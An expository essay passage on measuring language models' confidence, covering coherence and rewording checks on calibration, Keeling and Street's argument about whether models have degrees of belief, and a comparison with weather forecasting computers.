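Coherence checks are especially useful for forecasts because they don't require waiting for the outcome. Suppose a model gives a party a 40% chance of winning an election, a 50% chance of a recession if it wins, and a 30% chance that both happen. The last number should be $0.4 \times 0.5 = 20\%$. This check works even if the party loses and nobody can score the conditional forecast. A coherence check can also show the minimum size of an error. If a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation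 add up to 120%, at least one of them is off by ten points or more, whatever the correct probabilities are. The model that Damani and colleagues trained with a calibration reward often failed a similar check on mutually exclusive answers.

### Rewording the prompt and changing the answer

A probability should also stay the same when only the wording changes. Xia and colleagues tested this for ten ways of estimating confidence, including stated confidence, token probabilities and probes. They tried ten wordings of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared the confidence in answers with the same meaning. On SciQ and PopQA, the standard deviation of the confidence was between 1 and 11 points, depending on the method, and only 1 or 2 points for stated confidence.

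Stated confidence also hardly changed when the answer did. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and compared the gap in stated confidence between answers with different meanings to the gap between answers with the same meaning. The two gaps differed by only about 3 points on SciQ and 7 on PopQA. If a model is 80% sure that a film came out in 1994, it can be at most 20% sure of 1996, so its confidence in the two answers should differ by at least 60 points. Much of the stability may therefore come from the model giving nearly the same number to any answer.

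Calibration tests can fail to detect that an estimator ignores the answer. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues used an estimator that gave the true difficulty of each question, whatever the answer was. Its calibration error was 0.01. It would help in deciding which questions to send to an expert, but not in choosing between two answers to the same question.

The study reworded the instructions but not the questions. Larger changes to a prompt can have much larger effects, as Kim and Kang found when they scored the same answers after different text.

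### Whether language models have degrees of belief

A credence is a degree of belief. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute credences to a model usually mean it literally. The attributions can't be shorthand for token probabilities, because they concern claims about the world, such as who directed *Fight Club*, and not only which word comes next.

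On another possible reading, "confidence" just names a useful, calibrated number. Keeling and Street reject this reading because many of the researchers want models to be honest about their internal states. Stephanie Lin and colleagues, for example, warned that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. The warning makes sense only if the model's own confidence could differ from what it reports.

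Keeling and Street find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have credences, in the sense of mental states that help to cause behavior. A model that finds its way through a simulated space might have degrees of belief about that space, or it might rely on statistical patterns in language. Probes show that a model's activations contain information about truth, but not that the model represents a claim together with a degree of confidence in it.

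Their last argument is that the usual measurements may fail to track credences even if models have them:

- The model produces its stated confidence by random sampling, so a single reply may not give the number that reflects its credence.
- The frequency of an answer depends on settings that the user chooses. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 turns a 60–40 split between two answers into 69–31, and raising it to 2 gives 55–45. Keeling and Street accept that a temperature of 1 may be the natural choice, but they see no established reason why frequencies at that setting should match credences.
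- Token probabilities belong to words, while credences belong to claims. One can add up "yes", "sure" and "absolutely", but there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". The probabilities also change when somebody rephrases the question.

The objection from randomness is weak, because averaging many replies reduces the randomness, and Keeling and Street note that people's reports of their confidence probably vary too. The problem of combining "yes" with "probably" is more serious, because any rule for combining them needs a justification.

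One reply is to define credences by choices instead of mental states, as economists often do. A model would be 70% confident in a claim if it accepted bets that are favorable at a 70% probability and refused those that aren't. Keeling and Street set this definition aside because the researchers they discuss don't use choices as evidence. Adopting it wouldn't remove the difficulty. The small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested often stated high confidence and then chose to pass, so their choices would imply different credences from their words.

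A more practical reply is that users don't need a belief, only a number they can rely on. Foster and Hart describe a traveler who lands in an unfamiliar city and hears a forecast of rain. If the forecasts are calibrated, the traveler can take an umbrella whenever the chance is above 70%, and a more cautious traveler can take one above 20%. Neither needs to know how the forecaster produced the number. Foster and Hart also mention a large online retailer whose sales forecasts were miscalibrated, so its buyers had learned to order more than forecast. When the retailer switched to a more accurate, calibrated model, it lost money until the buyers stopped correcting for the old errors.

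Keeling and Street don't deny that calibrated numbers are useful, but they argue that researchers mean more than this by confidence. Overall calibration isn't enough for a user, who also needs the number to be calibrated on their kind of question, to separate likely answers from unlikely ones, and to be consistent with the model's other answers.

### The same doubts about a weather computer

Most of Keeling and Street's doubts about measurement also apply to a weather service's computer, though nobody thinks the computer believes it will rain. If 35 of 50 simulations show rain, another 50 with different random variations could easily show 32 or 38. The result also depends on settings the staff chose, such as how much to vary the starting conditions. And the staff need a rule for turning the simulated rainfall into a chance of rain at one gauge.

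The forecast still has meaning despite these doubts, because the weather service's claim is about rain. The staff can choose the settings and the rule that work best, then check the resulting forecasts against the gauges. Researchers can treat a language model's percentage the same way if they claim only that it predicts how often the answers are correct. The doubts are then ordinary questions about how to build a good forecast.

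The weather computer does have an advantage in coherence. If 35 of its 50 simulations show rain, the other 15 don't, so the probabilities of rain and no rain always add up to 100%. Counting the same simulations also gives consistent chances of rain on Friday, on Saturday and on both days. A language model usually produces each percentage in a separate reply, and nothing ensures that those percentages are consistent.

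Dawid's conflict between coherence and calibration is also harmless for a computer system, because nobody has to explain how the system could have been certain of its own calibration. Dawid notes that people use such a system only while it seems to work, and modify or discard it when its predictions clearly conflict with reality.

The question of belief still matters for honesty. A record of the rain is enough to show that a weather computer's 70% is too high, but to show that a language model expresses more confidence than it has, researchers would have to measure its confidence separately from what it writes. Keeling and Street doubt that current methods can do this reliably.
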